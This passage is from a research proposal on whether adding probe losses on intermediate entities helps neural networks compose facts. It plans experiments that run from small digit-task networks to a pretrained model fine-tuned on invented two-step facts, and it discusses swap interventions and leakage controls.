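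With twenty seeds per arm, the nine arms of the digit task and the five arms of the three-step version require 280 networks. Every arm should get the same number of trials for choosing settings such as λ, and those trials should use only the pilot splits. Zhou and colleagues set a good example by fixing their methods, the range of settings and the statistical analysis before generating the final test problems, and by treating a comparison as inconclusive if its confidence interval included zero.

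### From small networks to a pretrained model

A clear result in these networks would not show how a large language model behaves. The digit task has ten known values and a fixed location for each, while a language model represents many thousands of people and places. A large model also starts fine-tuning with circuits from pretraining, and a probe loss might connect to one of them instead of creating a new one. Conversely, a method that works in a small network might fail in a large one, which has more ways to bypass the supervised state.

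Results may not even carry over between small networks. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, tested the identity examples of Lin and colleagues on a denser set of facts, with 200 entities and 20 relations. Without two-step training questions, these examples did not lead to composition, although they had in a simpler task.

An intermediate experiment could use the addition of long numbers. Shaw and colleagues have compiled a program that does this with 884 rules, and inputs of up to three digits determine all the rules it needs for longer numbers. The program would provide a larger reference circuit in which the network has to carry repeatedly.

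The follow-up in a pretrained model could use two-step questions about invented facts, as Balesni and colleagues did, but with more training examples that combine the facts. Each linking entity should be reachable through several relations. For example, Hay could be Russ's spouse, another person's employer and a third person's neighbour. Training questions would ask for Hay's birthplace through some of these people, but not through Russ. A test question asking where Russ's spouse was born would then combine familiar parts, as a held-out pair does in the digit task.

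The probe loss should also cover the wording of the test questions, without their answers. The model would learn to represent Hay after reading "Russ's spouse" but would receive no label for the city. This addresses the main weakness of the earlier experiment, but the experimenter should still check that the model represents Hay on these questions before drawing conclusions about composition.

The main arms would use training on answers only, an added probe loss on the linking entity, an added probe loss on an irrelevant entity, and counterfactual training that swaps the linking entity. Another arm should change only how the training data presents the facts. Venuto and Venuto trained an eight-layer transformer on two-step questions that left out 5 per cent of the facts. They then presented every fact a second time, with a placeholder that moved its relation to the position of the second relation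 in a two-step question. The network learned to combine the held-out facts without any loss on its hidden states.

The gain depended on a link between the two groups of facts. The network still failed to combine the withheld facts if only those facts appeared in the new format, or if the researchers removed all the two-step training questions. To show that internal supervision adds something, a probe loss in a pretrained model would have to do better than this kind of change to the data. Venuto and Venuto caution that their format may not transfer to larger models, where the stages of a computation may be harder to identify.

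To test whether a model uses a value, the experimenter should copy the whole hidden state at a chosen token and layer from one question to another. If a learned swap fails in a large model, that may not mean the model doesn't use the value. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used 1,024 pairs of addition problems to search two versions of a model for a representation of the carry that could be swapped between problems. On new problems, the swaps produced the right altered answer only 1.6 per cent of the time in one version and 12.5 per cent in the other. The model may have no such variable, or the search may have missed it.

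The test questions must also rule out other ways to reach the answer. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of programs, and it was significantly more accurate on new programs when the training set contained equivalent ones. In the follow-up, Russ should therefore never appear in the same training document as his spouse's birthplace.

Fine-tuning the model 20 times with different invented facts would show how reliable each method is for that model. But all 20 runs would start from the same pretrained weights, so they would provide little evidence about other models. The small-network result would transfer if the training conditions ranked in the same order in several model families. If the probe loss made the linking entity readable on test questions but only counterfactual training led to correct answers, the missing part would again be the later computation that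 uses the entity.
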